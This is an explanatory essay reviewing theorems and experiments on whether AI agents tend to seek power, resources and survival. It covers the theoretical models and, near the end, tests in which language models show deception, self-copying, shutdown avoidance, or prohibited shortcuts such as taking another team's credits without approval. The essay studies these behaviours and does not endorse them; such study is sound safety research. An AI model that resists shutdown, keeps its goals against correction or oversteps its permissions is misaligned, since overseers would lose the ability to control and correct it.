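The agent is indifferent to a region if its utility from that region is the same whatever happens there. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan for a region a *cheap lunch* if it produces new resources and eventually replaces any it needed to start. Their example is building solar panels, which eventually generate more energy than was used to build them.

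Their first theorem concerns a region to which the agent is indifferent. If the region contains a cheap lunch that doesn't take resources an optimal strategy needs elsewhere, at least one optimal strategy gathers resources there. This is a weak result, because another optimal strategy may leave the region alone. By the second theorem, if the region's resources also make possible a better outcome elsewhere than the agent could otherwise achieve, every optimal strategy gathers resources there. The third theorem extends this to an agent that does care about the region, if the gain elsewhere exceeds the most that the region's own state could matter to the agent.

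Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a universe made of bits. The agent can burn a bit, destroying it to gain one unit of energy, or spend one unit to flip a bit between 0 and 1. It wants as many 1s as possible, but gives some regions more weight than others. Suppose a home region contains four 0s, each worth 1 if changed to a 1, and a distant region contains four 1s, each worth w. If the agent leaves the distant region alone, it has to burn two home bits to change the other two, for a total of 2 + 4w. If it burns the whole distant region, it can change all four home bits, for a total of 4. Burning only part of the distant region is never better than both of these options. The agent therefore burns the distant region when w is below 1/2 and leaves it intact when w is above 1/2. The third theorem gives the same threshold, since the gain at home is 2 and the distant region matters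 by at most 4w.

This result needs no distribution over objectives. Splitting one of the distant region's states into a thousand variants would not change it either, as long as the agent valued them all equally and could do the same things in each. But the result does not show how many objectives meet its condition. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that "most agents" will have a strong incentive to gather resources, which the theorems do not establish. They do not cover an agent that mainly wants the distant region left as it is. Thorstad argues that the model is really about trade-offs between values, and adds little to what people already knew about them. That seems too dismissive of the second theorem, which shows that an agent's indifference to a region does not protect that region. The criticism is fair to the third, where the result depends entirely on how much the agent cares.

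Whoever applies the model must also decide what counts as a region and what counts as a resource. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that real physics has no sharp boundaries between regions and that no real agent can find the best strategy in a complicated world. They also acknowledge that their agent stands outside the universe it acts on, so they can represent the agent's death only by adding a special rule that takes away its effective actions.

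They nevertheless apply the model to the Earth, and argue that a powerful agent with no preferences about humans would leave them alone only if taking their resources used up more resources than it gained. They think this is implausible because each square metre of land receives on the order of ten million joules of sunlight a day, but they don't estimate how much the agent would use up.

### Variables that affect distant places

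The researcher John Wentworth complained that a Markov decision process treats each state as an indivisible object. In a strategy game, players constantly create and destroy units and buildings, but over a long game each side's resources matter most. A list of complete game states does not show this. Wentworth wanted an account that begins with the structure of the world, and he proposed describing the world as a network of variables that affect one another.

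His idea is that an agent can control many things nearby, but only a few of them affect anything far away. Agents that want to influence distant things will therefore compete for control of the same few variables, even if they want different results. Suppose a workshop has ten switches, each of which adds one crate to the daily shipment when it is on. The switches have 1,024 possible settings, but only the number of crates, from 0 to 10, affects the distant town that receives the shipment. An agent can use the workshop to influence the town only by controlling that number. If each switch could also be painted in any of a thousand colours, the workshop would have far more possible states, but the town would still receive between 0 and 10 crates.

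The proposal therefore avoids the problem with flavours of candy by restricting the objectives, as long as the flavour makes no difference to anything distant. An agent that wants the third switch on for its own sake has no reason to care about the number of crates. Turner welcomed the proposal but noted that an agent may also be indifferent to the distant outcome. He suggested that Wentworth's claim should be that such agents care only about controlling the few influential variables, if they care at all.

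Wentworth expected his account to agree with POWER eventually and hoped the two together would explain which features of an environment make a subgoal useful. He proposed the idea as a research direction and did not prove a theorem. A theorem would have to define how far away counts as "far" and how many variables count as "few".

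## Stating how strongly a subgoal recurs

The word "many" in "useful for many objectives" also needs a definition. It could mean that an action is the better choice at least as often as not, more often than not, or almost always. Turner and colleagues use "most" in the weakest of these senses, so an exact tie within an orbit would qualify. "Ubiquitous" suggests something closer to "almost always". Christian Tarsney defines all three strengths in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* and proves which of them hold for several kinds of power.

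### Random agents in decision trees

Tarsney describes a situation with a decision tree instead of an MDP. At some points in the tree the agent chooses a branch, and at others chance selects one with fixed probabilities. The tree is finite, every path ends in an outcome, and there are at least three outcomes. Utilities range from 0 to 1, and the agent maximises its expected utility, the average utility of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities. There are no rewards along the way and no discount rate, which makes the waiting environment simpler. The agent takes candy, or waits and then takes chocolate or a hug, and waiting does not reduce the utility of either.

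A strategy specifies what the agent will do at every choice, and it may involve randomising. Each strategy results in a *lottery*, which is a list of the probabilities of each outcome. If the outcomes are listed in the order candy, chocolate, hug, an agent that takes candy gets (1, 0, 0). An agent that waits can get (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) or any mixture of them, such as (0, 1/2, 1/2) if it tosses a coin. For an agent that maximises expected utility, all that matters about a position is the set of lotteries it can still get from there.

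In this framework, a random agent has a utility function drawn from a distribution that meets three conditions. The distribution is *symmetric* if swapping utilities between outcomes never changes how likely an assignment of utilities is. It is *regular* if every region of possible assignments with nonzero volume has nonzero probability. It is *almost surely non-uniform* if the agent has zero probability of valuing all outcomes equally, since a system with no preferences hardly counts as an agent. The utilities don't have to be independent or evenly spread. When two options are equally good, the agent picks one at random.

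Tarsney represents an instrumental goal as a ranking of positions. Suppose an agent must choose between two actions, and the ranking places the position that one leads to above the position that the other leads to. The ranking is

- *weakly* instrumentally convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the higher position as the lower one
- *strictly* instrumentally convergent if it is more likely to choose the higher position
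- *absolutely* instrumentally convergent if it chooses the higher position with probability 1.

This has to hold for every pair of positions that the ranking compares, and for every distribution that meets the three conditions.

In the waiting environment, a random agent waits with probability 2/3 under all of these distributions, because by symmetry each treat is equally likely to be its favourite and it breaks ties evenly at random. A ranking that places waiting above candy could therefore be strictly convergent, but not absolutely convergent.

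### Four kinds of power

Tarsney understands power as the ability to influence how likely outcomes are. An agent has more power in a position that offers a larger set of lotteries, but "larger" can mean several things.

| Relation | What the more powerful position offers | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Every lottery the other position offers, and at least one more | Strict |
| Interiority | Every lottery the other position offers, with room to shift the odds in every direction | Absolute |
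| Permuted inclusion | The same as inclusion, after relabelling the other position's outcomes | Weak |
| Permuted interiority | The same as interiority, after relabelling the other position's outcomes | Strict |

Inclusion works like a choice between a shop that sells chocolate and hugs and a shop that also sells candy. Agents that like candy best go to the larger shop, and the rest choose a shop at random. If no agent likes two treats equally, the larger shop gets 1/3 of agents plus half of the other 2/3, or 2/3 in total. The general proof has the same structure. For any lottery that only the larger set contains, some utility function ranks it above everything in the smaller set, and so do all sufficiently similar utility functions. Regularity gives those functions a positive probability, and no agent does worse with the larger set, so a majority of agents choose it. The majority can be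 tiny. If one shop sells 1,000 treats and the other sells all but one of them, the larger shop attracts only 50.05% of agents.

Interiority is a stronger condition. Suppose one machine dispenses candy, chocolate or a hug with equal probability, and a second machine lets the agent move up to 0.1 of probability from any treat to any other. An agent that values chocolate at 0.9, candy at 0.6 and a hug at 0.3 has an expected utility of 0.6 at the first machine. At the second, it can raise this to 0.66 by moving 0.1 of probability from the hug to chocolate. Every agent that prefers some treat to another can gain in the same way, so a random agent chooses the second machine with probability 1.

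Both relations require the more powerful position to offer the same lotteries as the other. That rules out comparing candy with waiting, because an agent that waits can no longer get candy. Permuted inclusion removes this restriction by allowing outcomes to swap labels, much as Turner and colleagues do in their theorems. If candy and chocolate swap labels, the lottery (1, 0, 0) becomes (0, 1, 0), which an agent can get by waiting. Waiting therefore gives more power under permuted inclusion.

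Permuted inclusion is at least weakly convergent because the distribution is symmetric. A random agent is equally likely to prefer a set of lotteries or its relabelled copy, and adding lotteries to the copy can't make it less attractive. But it might not make it more attractive either. In Tarsney's counterexample, going up leads to the lottery (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). Going down leads to a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). The lower position has more power, since swapping the first two outcomes turns the upper lottery into one of the lower ones. With candy, chocolate and a hug as the outcomes, and a hug worth 0.3, the expected utilities are:

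| Utilities | Up | Down, (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) | Down, (1/6, 2/3, 1/6) | Best move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| candy 0.6, chocolate 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.75 | down |
| candy 0.9, chocolate 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.60 | up |

The probability of a hug is the same in all three lotteries, so only the preference between candy and chocolate matters. Agents that prefer chocolate go down and agents that prefer candy go up, so each move is equally likely. The extra lottery below benefits only agents that would have gone down anyway.

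Permuted interiority restores a strict majority. Suppose an agent that goes down can also move 0.01 of probability between any two treats. An agent that values candy at 0.61, chocolate at 0.60 and a hug at 0.90 can expect 0.655 if it goes up. Without the adjustment, it can expect at most 0.653 if it goes down. Moving 0.01 from chocolate to the hug raises this to 0.656, so the agent now goes down. No agent that already preferred going down switches to going up, so going down becomes more likely than going up.

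### Survival, information and resources

These relations cover several of the subgoals that Omohundro and Bostrom listed. An agent that no longer exists can't influence anything, so its death leaves a single lottery. Tarsney suggests that a surviving agent could usually get the same lottery by doing nothing, in which case survival offers more power by inclusion. Survival typically offers more power by interiority too. Tarsney acknowledges that this involves some idealisation. For example, an idle computer still uses electricity, and an agent that wanted the electricity to go to a hospital might not be able to achieve this if it stayed switched on.

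Information works in a similar way. An agent that learns something for free can always ignore it, so it loses no lotteries. Suppose one of two closed boxes contains chocolate and the other a hug, with equal probability. An agent that picks a box without looking gets (0, 1/2, 1/2) whichever box it picks. If it looks first, it can get chocolate for certain, a hug for certain, or any mixture. This is inclusion but not interiority, because looking doesn't help an agent get candy. An agent that likes chocolate and hugs equally gains nothing by looking, but if such exact ties have probability zero, every random agent looks. The result is closely related to I. J. Good's theorem that free information never has negative value for an agent that maximises expected utility.

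Money, energy and computing power could satisfy interiority if they helped an agent achieve any outcome it chose. Tarsney regards the connection between resources and interiority as weaker, because few resources are that general.

### Whether the results are trivial

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow argues that some definitions of power make the claim trivial. If power is the ability to pursue one's ends effectively without incurring costs, then it is useful by definition. But cost-free birthday candles are useful in the same sense, and nobody expects superintelligent machines to use them. Gallow also considers defining power as having more options. This makes the claim less trivial but possibly false, because more options take more effort to choose from and may make other people resentful.

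Tarsney replies that the results about inclusion and interiority are elementary but still informative, because they unify the claims about survival, information and resources and imply that agents may give something up to gain power. For instance, the agent at the plain machine would try to reach the better one even if failure meant getting a hug, its least favourite treat, as long as the probability of failure was below 1/6. Any agent with a preference among the three treats would accept a 13% risk of getting the one it likes least. Tarsney adds that the definition Gallow criticises is relative to an agent's own ends, whereas a set of lotteries is the same whatever the agent wants.

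Interiority answers the comparison with candles well, because it distinguishes them from general-purpose resources. A free candle may add a few lotteries, but it doesn't help an agent make whatever it wants more likely. Gallow's point about what an agent gives up to gain power is harder to answer. Under inclusion and interiority, the more powerful position offers everything the other does, so an agent gives up nothing by taking it. The theorems don't establish how often real options are related in this way. Tarsney thinks they rarely are, if ever, because almost every real choice closes off something that another would have kept open.

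### Positions that no ranking can order

A numerical score would avoid gaps in the ranking. One score that Tarsney considers is the average, over all events (sets of outcomes), of the highest probability that the agent could give each event. But Tarsney proves that no ranking of all positions, by this score or any other, can be even weakly convergent.

The proof compares two kinds of influence. A *veto* lets the agent rule out one outcome and makes the rest equally likely. A *boost* lets it make one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. With three treats, a veto leaves two treats at 1/2 each, and a boost gives one treat 3/5 and the others 1/5 each. An agent that considers two treats perfect and one worthless, which Tarsney describes as easy to please, expects a value of 1 from the veto and 4/5 from the boost. An agent that considers one treat perfect and two worthless, which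 he describes as hard to please, expects 1/2 from the veto and 3/5 from the boost. A population can consist almost entirely of either kind of agent and still meet the three conditions, so neither kind of influence wins a majority under every distribution.

Less extreme populations can also differ in whether the veto is better for most agents. Suppose we rescale an agent's utilities so that its favourite treat is worth 1, its least favourite 0 and the other m. The veto is worth (1 + m)/2 and the boost (3 + m)/5, so the veto is better when m is above 1/3. If the original utilities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the veto is better for two thirds of agents. If each utility is instead the cube of a uniform draw, so that most treats are worth little, the veto is better for only about 43%.

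Tarsney's score is 0.6875 for the veto and 0.65 for the boost. This order matches the majority in the first population but not in the second, and the reverse order would match only the second. POWER ranks every position, but only after someone has chosen a distribution of objectives.

### Agents close to absolute power

Tarsney defines *absolute power* as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent that maximises expected utility would prefer any other position. An agent that values chocolate at 0.9, candy at 0.6 and a hug at 0.3 expects 0.75 from the veto and 0.72 from the boost, but absolute power would give it 0.9. Near-absolute power is almost as good. With a 0.99 chance of getting its chosen treat and a hug otherwise, the agent would expect 0.894. The veto and the boost are both clearly worse than this, so the agent doesn't need to settle which of them is better.

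Tarsney therefore thinks that instrumental convergence predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining nearly complete control than about agents in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people face rivals, and where seeking power is risky and may mean giving up a quiet life. Even an agent that could gain near-absolute power may not try if it would have to risk or give up too much, or if it already expects to get most of what it wants.

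Tarsney leaves open how often a random agent would gamble on power with a limited chance of success, but we can easily calculate this in a small case. Suppose an agent that does nothing gets candy, chocolate or a hug with equal probability. If it bids for absolute power and succeeds, it can take any of the three, but if it fails, it gets the one it likes least. If agents' utilities for the three are drawn independently from the same uniform distribution, no agent bids when the chance of success is 1/3 or lower, half bid at 1/2, and all bid at 2/3 or higher.

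Power in this sense doesn't have to come at anyone's expense. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each so deferential that they would accept any toppings another suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. When agents want different things and won't defer to each other, one agent's power comes at least partly at the others' expense. Thorstad adds that even if many agents are likely to pursue power, it doesn't follow that they would pursue enough of it to disempower humanity permanently.

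### Gallow's three biases

Gallow also studies an agent with random desires, a superintelligence named Sia, but makes different assumptions. Sia assigns a value to each *world*, a complete way that things could turn out. The values of different worlds are independent, and their distributions are symmetric around the same mean. Tarsney does not assume independence and allows asymmetric distributions, such as the one with cubed utilities.

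Gallow's worlds are also detailed enough to record which action Sia chose. If Sia loves calculating digits of pi, she may not want to take time off to disempower humanity, and a model that left out how she spends her time couldn't represent this. But then two different actions never lead to the same world, so no lottery is available after both, and inclusion and interiority can't rank the resulting positions. Only the permuted relations might, and neither of those is absolutely convergent. Tarsney similarly acknowledges that an agent with a strong enough aversion to seeking power won't seek it, so no goal would be absolutely convergent if agents could have such aversions. Claims of weak or strict convergence might still hold, because a random agent is presumably as likely to be attracted to seeking power as averse to it.

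Gallow proves that, for any two actions in a one-off decision, Sia is as likely to prefer one as the other. This follows from the symmetry of her desires, which makes the difference in expected utility as likely to be positive as negative. Three biases appear when there are more than two actions or a sequence of choices.

Sia tends to favour actions that leave less to chance. Gallow proves this by assuming that the values of worlds follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with the same spread for every world. Suppose that two actions each lead to one certain world, while a third leads to one of four other worlds with equal probability. Each of the first two actions has a 36% chance of being best, and the third has a 28% chance. The third action's expected utility is an average of four values, so it is less often extreme and therefore less often the highest.

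Sia's next bias is towards keeping her present desires. In Gallow's example, she can keep her desires and then choose between *a* and *b*, or change them so that she will choose *a*. Changing them leads to one world, while keeping them gives her a choice of two, as in the waiting environment. If the values of these three worlds come from the same distribution, she keeps her desires with probability 2/3.

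Sia is also biased towards actions that leave her more choices later. Suppose she is offered a different prize each day and the game ends when she takes one. On the first day she compares that day's prize with the best of the others. With ten prizes whose values come from the same distribution, she waits with probability 9/10. Gallow finds this bias both in agents that commit to a complete plan at the start and in agents that reconsider at each step, though its size may differ between the two.

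Gallow doesn't think these biases amount to a drive for power. If Sia improved her own intelligence, her future choices might become harder to predict, so the bias against chance could make her less likely to do it. The outcome of trying to eliminate humanity would depend on how people responded, which is also hard to predict. A future without other agents might involve fewer choices, since dealing with others forces an agent to make decisions. Sia might resist being shut down and altered in order to keep her desires, but people could also be useful to her. And a more likely choice can still be unlikely. For example, people asked for a number up to a billion choose 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but few choose either.

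A bias towards having more choices can make an agent risk its life. Gallow imagines that Sia can end a game safely or play a round of Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. With up to nine rounds, she has ten plans, and only one is to stop before the first round. If all ten are equally likely, she plays at least once with probability 9/10. This result requires Sia to value survival after two rounds separately from survival after none. If she cared only about whether she was alive at the end, she would play only if she preferred to be dead, which is true of half of random agents.

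### Single plans and shared first steps

Gallow posted a draft of *Instrumental Convergence?* for comments. One commenter described an environment in which an agent could improve its technology or gather resources early and use them later, and expected most random agents to do so. Gallow replied that he was confident only of what he had proved, that an agent committed to a plan from the start is equally likely to prefer either of two plans. He wrote that power-seeking plans are more numerous but leave more to chance, and that he could not tell which effect would be larger in the commenter's example.

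The commenter responded that even odds between any two plans don't count against instrumental convergence, because nearly all the best plans could start by improving technology even if each had only even odds of beating a given plan that didn't. In the waiting environment, a patient agent with independent uniform rewards is equally likely to prefer candy or chocolate, and equally likely to prefer candy or a hug, yet waiting is the best first move with probability 2/3. Gallow's result about pairs of plans is correct, but a claim that a first step recurs has to group the plans that share that step.

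The commenter also proposed a version of the example without either of the effects Gallow had mentioned. In this version, the environment is predictable, and the agent has the same number of actions available whether or not it improves its technology.

The answer in that case depends on whether the values of different worlds are independent. Suppose a dial starts at 5. The agent can choose a tool that moves it by 0.1 or one that moves it by 1, and then turn the dial once, up or down. If the four readings have independent values from the same distribution, each tool is best half the time. If instead each agent wants the dial as close as possible to a target, and targets are spread evenly from 0 to 10, the stronger tool is best for 89% of agents, although neither tool offers more choices or leaves more to chance.

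Several commenters objected to the assumption of independence, arguing that an agent would probably value similar worlds similarly. Another doubted that Gallow's models matched reality, and Gallow replied that his way of spreading probabilities over Sia's desires was the most natural he could come up with and asked what distribution a critic would use instead. Tarsney's framework doesn't include the agents with targets either. Its symmetry condition makes an agent as likely to give similar utilities to readings of 4.9 and 6 as to readings of 4.9 and 5.1.

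## Moving from optimal behaviour to trained systems

The agents in these theorems already have an objective and choose whatever serves it best. Engineers usually build AI systems by running a training process that adjusts a neural network, and the network may end up with an objective nobody chose, or with habits that serve no objective well. So even if waiting is optimal for two thirds of objectives, it does not follow that two thirds of trained agents would wait. Turner and colleagues acknowledged this gap. They used optimal policies to represent highly intelligent agents, and expected later work to extend the theory to the policies that real systems learn.

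### Reasons for pursuing a useful subgoal

Thorstad labels the two halves of Bostrom's thesis *Goal Realization* (what would help agents achieve their goals) and *Goal Pursuit* (what agents will pursue). An optimality theorem can allow for his point that agents have several goals, because a reward function can include everything the agent cares about. If the reward function penalises robbery heavily enough, robbing a bank is not optimal. Thorstad also mentions, but does not explore, the problem that those who argue from Goal Realization to Goal Pursuit usually assume that an artificial agent has goals and optimises them.

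He informally tested OpenAI's language model GPT-4o by asking it to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. The model refused on moral grounds, although the tumours might have served the stated aim. The exchange illustrates the difference between an action being useful for an aim and a system pursuing it, but it is weak evidence about pursuit because the model only had to describe what it would do.

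In his exchange with Turner over names, Ngo also distinguished two kinds of reasons a trained agent might have for pursuing a subgoal such as survival. The reasons are instrumental if survival helps with something else, and final if training has led the agent to value survival for its own sake.

In the waiting environment, suppose an engineer trains an agent that always finds chocolate after it waits. The agent might wait because it wants chocolate and expects to find it there. Or it might have come to value the wait state itself, because reward always followed. Agents of either kind would behave identically during training. If the engineer then removes the chocolate and the hug, and both agents know this, the agent that wants chocolate takes candy, while the agent that values the wait state still waits.

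Ngo's "training goal convergence thesis" holds that training in many different environments would give agents similar goals. Turner liked this name because a "goal" can be either instrumental or final. The theorems about optimal behaviour support convergence only on instrumental goals, so counting how many trained agents wait, without checking why, would not test the theorems.

### Retargetable procedures

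Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, drop the assumption that agents behave optimally. They consider any procedure that takes in a setting, such as a reward function, and gives the probability of each outcome. If the outcomes are divided into two sets, A and B, the procedure is *retargetable* from A to B when some permutation of the settings turns every setting that makes A more likely into one that makes B more likely.

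If n permutations do this and never produce the same setting twice, then in every orbit (here, all permuted versions of a setting) at least n times as many settings favour B as favour A.

The waiting environment shows how the counting works. Suppose A contains candy, B contains chocolate and the hug, and the agent goes for the treat with the highest reward. Two of the six ways of assigning 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 give candy the highest reward. Each row of the table starts with one of these two assignments and lists the rewards in the order candy, chocolate, hug.

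| Favours candy | After swapping candy and chocolate | After swapping candy and hug |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 | 0.6, 0.9, 0.3 | 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 |
| 0.9, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.3, 0.9, 0.6 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.9 |

Each swap moves the 0.9 to a treat that the agent can reach only by waiting. The four results are all different, so at least twice as many assignments favour waiting as favour candy. The general proof uses the same counting argument. It requires each swap to change which set the procedure favours, even if the procedure doesn't find the best option.

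The setting doesn't have to describe an objective. In one of Turner and Tadepalli's examples, a Pac-Man agent takes a number from 1 to 6 as its setting. It runs into the ghost if the number is 1 and escapes otherwise. Swapping 1 with any of the other five numbers saves the agent, so five times as many settings lead to survival as to death. But this agent has no objective for survival to serve, so the theorem can show that a behaviour recurs without showing that it is a means to an end.

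A procedure that always chooses A is not retargetable, because no setting changes what it does. Turner gives imitation learning as a more practical example. An agent that copies human demonstrations never uses a reward function, so changing the reward function cannot redirect it.

Like the count of permuted reward functions that Thorstad criticises, this theorem weights every permuted setting equally. Splitting outcomes, as in Thorstad's Dreamland, would still change the count.

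### Agents that settle for good enough

Some researchers have hoped that an agent would be safer if it did not try to maximise anything. Turner tested this idea on *satisficers*, which pick at random among the plans that meet some standard. Suppose a satisficer in the waiting environment judges each plan by the treat it ends with and ignores the delay. The table shows how likely it is to wait under the six assignments of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3.

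| Lowest acceptable reward | Candy worth 0.9 | Candy worth 0.6 | Candy worth 0.3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 0.5 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 0.2 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

With the highest standard, only the best treat is good enough, so the satisficer behaves like a maximiser. With the lowest, it accepts any treat and picks one of the three at random, so even an agent that likes candy best will probably wait. Lowering the standard makes the probability of waiting more even across objectives but leaves the average at two thirds.

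This depends on the agent choosing at random among plans rather than first moves. An agent that tossed a coin between candy and waiting would wait only half the time. Turner and Tadepalli compare the two cases to driving to a randomly chosen destination and turning the steering wheel at random. A satisficer has to be competent enough to carry out whichever plan it picks.

### Montezuma's Revenge

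Turner and Tadepalli apply the idea to a larger environment, *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game about exploring a temple full of traps. The player starts on a platform and can move up, down, left or right, or jump. Suppose every move except climbing down the ladder is fatal. If an agent has a separate reward for each immediate move and picks the highest, four times as many permutations of those rewards favour a fatal move as favour the ladder. But if the rewards are for what the agent sees much later in the game, most permutations favour survival, because a living player can reach more screens. Both procedures are retargetable, and they have opposite tendencies. Before using the theorem, one therefore has to know which outcomes a change in the setting would redirect the agent towards.

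Turner and Tadepalli then ask whether agents would leave the first room. They imagine an agent that chooses which screen it will see after 1,000 steps. Leaving makes far more screens possible, since there are other rooms to see and more combinations of points and items to collect. An agent that reaches its highest-reward screen therefore leaves under most permutations of the rewards.

Real learning algorithms can't search through every possible screen. The next part of the analysis rewards the agent for the items it holds at the end, with a fixed value for each key, sword, torch or amulet. DQN, a learning algorithm published in 2015, explores too poorly to get out of the first room. It never finds the items elsewhere, so changing their values cannot change its behaviour.

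A better explorer might reach three more rooms, one of which contains a sword. It can finish with nothing or a key if it stays in the first room, and with the sword or both items if it leaves. Because every item is given a positive value, the best plan is always to leave and collect both. Turner and Tadepalli argue that if such an agent stays for the key, swapping the values of the key and the sword would make it leave, but an agent following the best plan would leave without a swap. If the sword could have negative value, the best plan would sometimes be to stay.

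They did not train any agents for this analysis, which is partly informal. They speculate that better learning algorithms will generally be more retargetable, because an algorithm that can find many outcomes can learn to bring about whichever one the designer rewards. Retargetability would then be both useful and dangerous. They also list cases in which their results give less reason for concern, such as when an agent's goals match people's interests.

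### Goals that fit the training

Permuting rewards without restriction ignores what an agent has learned from training. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) restricts the count to the *training-compatible goal set*, which contains every reward function for which the trained agent's action is optimal in every state it visited during training.

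One example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent earns its reward by reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so an agent trying to reach the coin and an agent trying to reach the end would have done equally well. When experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar then imagine that a trained agent enters a new state in which it can shut down or carry on. They assume that it cannot return from there to any state it visited in training. The rewards of the states ahead had no effect on its training, so permuting them gives another training-compatible goal. If shutting down is optimal for one goal, another can be made by swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for some state that the agent can keep revisiting. The agent collects the shutdown reward only once but can collect the other many times, so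 after the swap it prefers to carry on. If n states allow such a swap, the agent prefers to avoid shutdown under at least n/(n + 1) of the training-compatible goals. The number of suitable states grows as the agent becomes more patient.

Suppose the agent can either shut down or settle in one of three rooms for good. The theorem implies that settling in a room is optimal for at least 75% of goals. With a discount rate of 0.9 and independent rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, the actual figure is 99.975%. Settling in a room is worth ten times the reward of a single visit, so shutting down is optimal only if its reward is at least ten times that of the best room.

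Krakovna and Kramar assume that rewards are never negative, and dropping this assumption can reverse the result. If we subtract 1 from every reward in the example, so that they lie between −1 and 0, only 14% of goals favour a room, because carrying on now brings a negative reward at every step, while shutting down brings one only once. Adding or subtracting a constant made no difference in the waiting environment because every course of action there continued forever.

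The paper also assumes that the agent has learned a goal, and that training selects this goal at random from the compatible set. The random selection is harder to accept. Because the new states share no constraints with the old ones, it implies that no amount of training would provide information about the agent's goal in the new states. The CoinRun agent's behaviour suggests otherwise, since it learned the wrong goal but pursued it consistently in new levels. If agents learn to value features shared by old and new states, many permutations of the new rewards describe goals that training is unlikely to produce.

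Ngo's later paper, *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), argues that training would reinforce goals that motivate power-seeking, rather than producing a goal at random. An agent with such a goal could expect supervisors to penalise bad behaviour, and so behave well to get high reward. Training would then strengthen the goal that led to the good behaviour. This would make power-seeking more common than if goals were drawn at random, but the argument depends on the agent already having a broad goal and understanding its supervision.

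### Turner's reassessment

In May 2023, Turner added a warning to his original LessWrong post on power-seeking. He still thought the post's narrow technical claims were correct, but called it "practically irrelevant to alignment". He objected to how it described the role of reward in reinforcement learning, and referred readers to his 2022 essay arguing that reward is not what a trained agent optimises.

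In the training methods Turner has in mind, reward determines how the algorithm updates the network. Actions that led to reward become more likely, and the network's other tendencies change along with them. This process doesn't guarantee that the trained network will represent the reward function or act to maximize reward in new situations. An agent rewarded for reaching chocolate might learn the goal of getting chocolate, the goal of waiting, or just to press the buttons that worked before.

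If Turner is right, we cannot predict what a trained agent will do by calculating the best policy for the reward function its designers used. He thought his later work with Tadepalli treated reward more realistically. We can apply the retargetability theorem with the whole training process as the procedure and the reward function as its setting, so the agent need not care about reward at all. But we then have to show that the training process is retargetable, which is mainly an experimental question for modern neural networks.

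### What an experiment has to vary

To test whether a subgoal recurs across objectives, an experimenter has to vary the objective, keep the environment the same, and count how often the subgoal appears. A small learner in the waiting environment illustrates such a count. The learner makes some practice attempts, tossing a fair coin whenever it has to choose between two moves, and then always repeats the course that earned the most. The table averages its behaviour over the six assignments of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, at a discount rate of 0.9.

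| Practice attempts | Share of trained agents that wait |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 53% |
| 5 | 59% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 67% |

With enough practice, the share of agents that wait approaches the two thirds that optimal policies would give. This fits Turner and Tadepalli's suggestion that better exploration makes a learner more retargetable. With only one attempt, each agent repeats whatever it happened to try, so half of them wait regardless of their objectives. A simple count would include these agents, so the experimenter also needs a condition in which waiting is useless, to see whether the agents stop.

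Turner suggested a larger version of this test in the video game Minecraft, in which designers would reward agents for reaching different patches of the map. Most patches are far away, so competent agents with different destinations might all begin by taming a horse. Retargetability could explain any habit the agents shared only if changing the reward changed where they went.

### Tests on language models

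Recent experiments on language models have measured behaviour that resembles the usual examples of instrumental subgoals. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested 16 versions of one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, saved at successive stages of its training. The tests came from InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 written scenarios that Yufei He and colleagues introduced in 2025 to cover behaviours such as deception, self-copying and avoiding shutdown. Another language model, GPT-4o, scored each answer for signs of the behaviour.

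The earliest version, trained on example answers, showed such signs in 25.0% of its responses. The figure rose to 38.2% after training on people's preferences between answers. The developers then used reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics problems. The rate reached 46.1% early in this stage but fell to 11.8% by the end. Compared with the earliest version, the final one stopped showing the behaviour in 13 scenarios and started showing it in 3. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time.

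The exact percentages are less reliable than the overall decline. A second model judging the same answers agreed with GPT-4o 69% of the time on average, and only 55% of the time at the peak. Some scenarios also encourage the behaviour. One prompts the model to explain how it would handle climate sceptics at a conference, including any steps that people might not immediately notice. A larger model from the same family showed a similar drop between its earliest and final versions, from 35.5% to 22.4%.

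This experiment holds the scenarios fixed and varies the stage of training, so it cannot show how many objectives a subgoal serves. It does show that the behaviour need not increase steadily as reinforcement learning continues. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that rewards for correct mathematics or code give a model little reason to gather resources or protect itself. They also point out that the final model may still have the underlying tendency but be less likely to express such reasoning.

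In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) measured actions instead of written answers. They gave ten models seven office-like tasks on a simulated computer. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut that the rules usually prohibited. In one task, a team is running out of cloud-computing credits, and the agent can take credits from another team without the required approval. Every model attempted eight versions of each task three times, for 1,680 runs in total.

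The agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models were responsible for 57 of these runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. The agents took the shortcut in 4 of 210 runs in the basic version of the tasks, and in 37 of 210 when the official procedure could not succeed. Telling the agents that success was critical did not change the rate.

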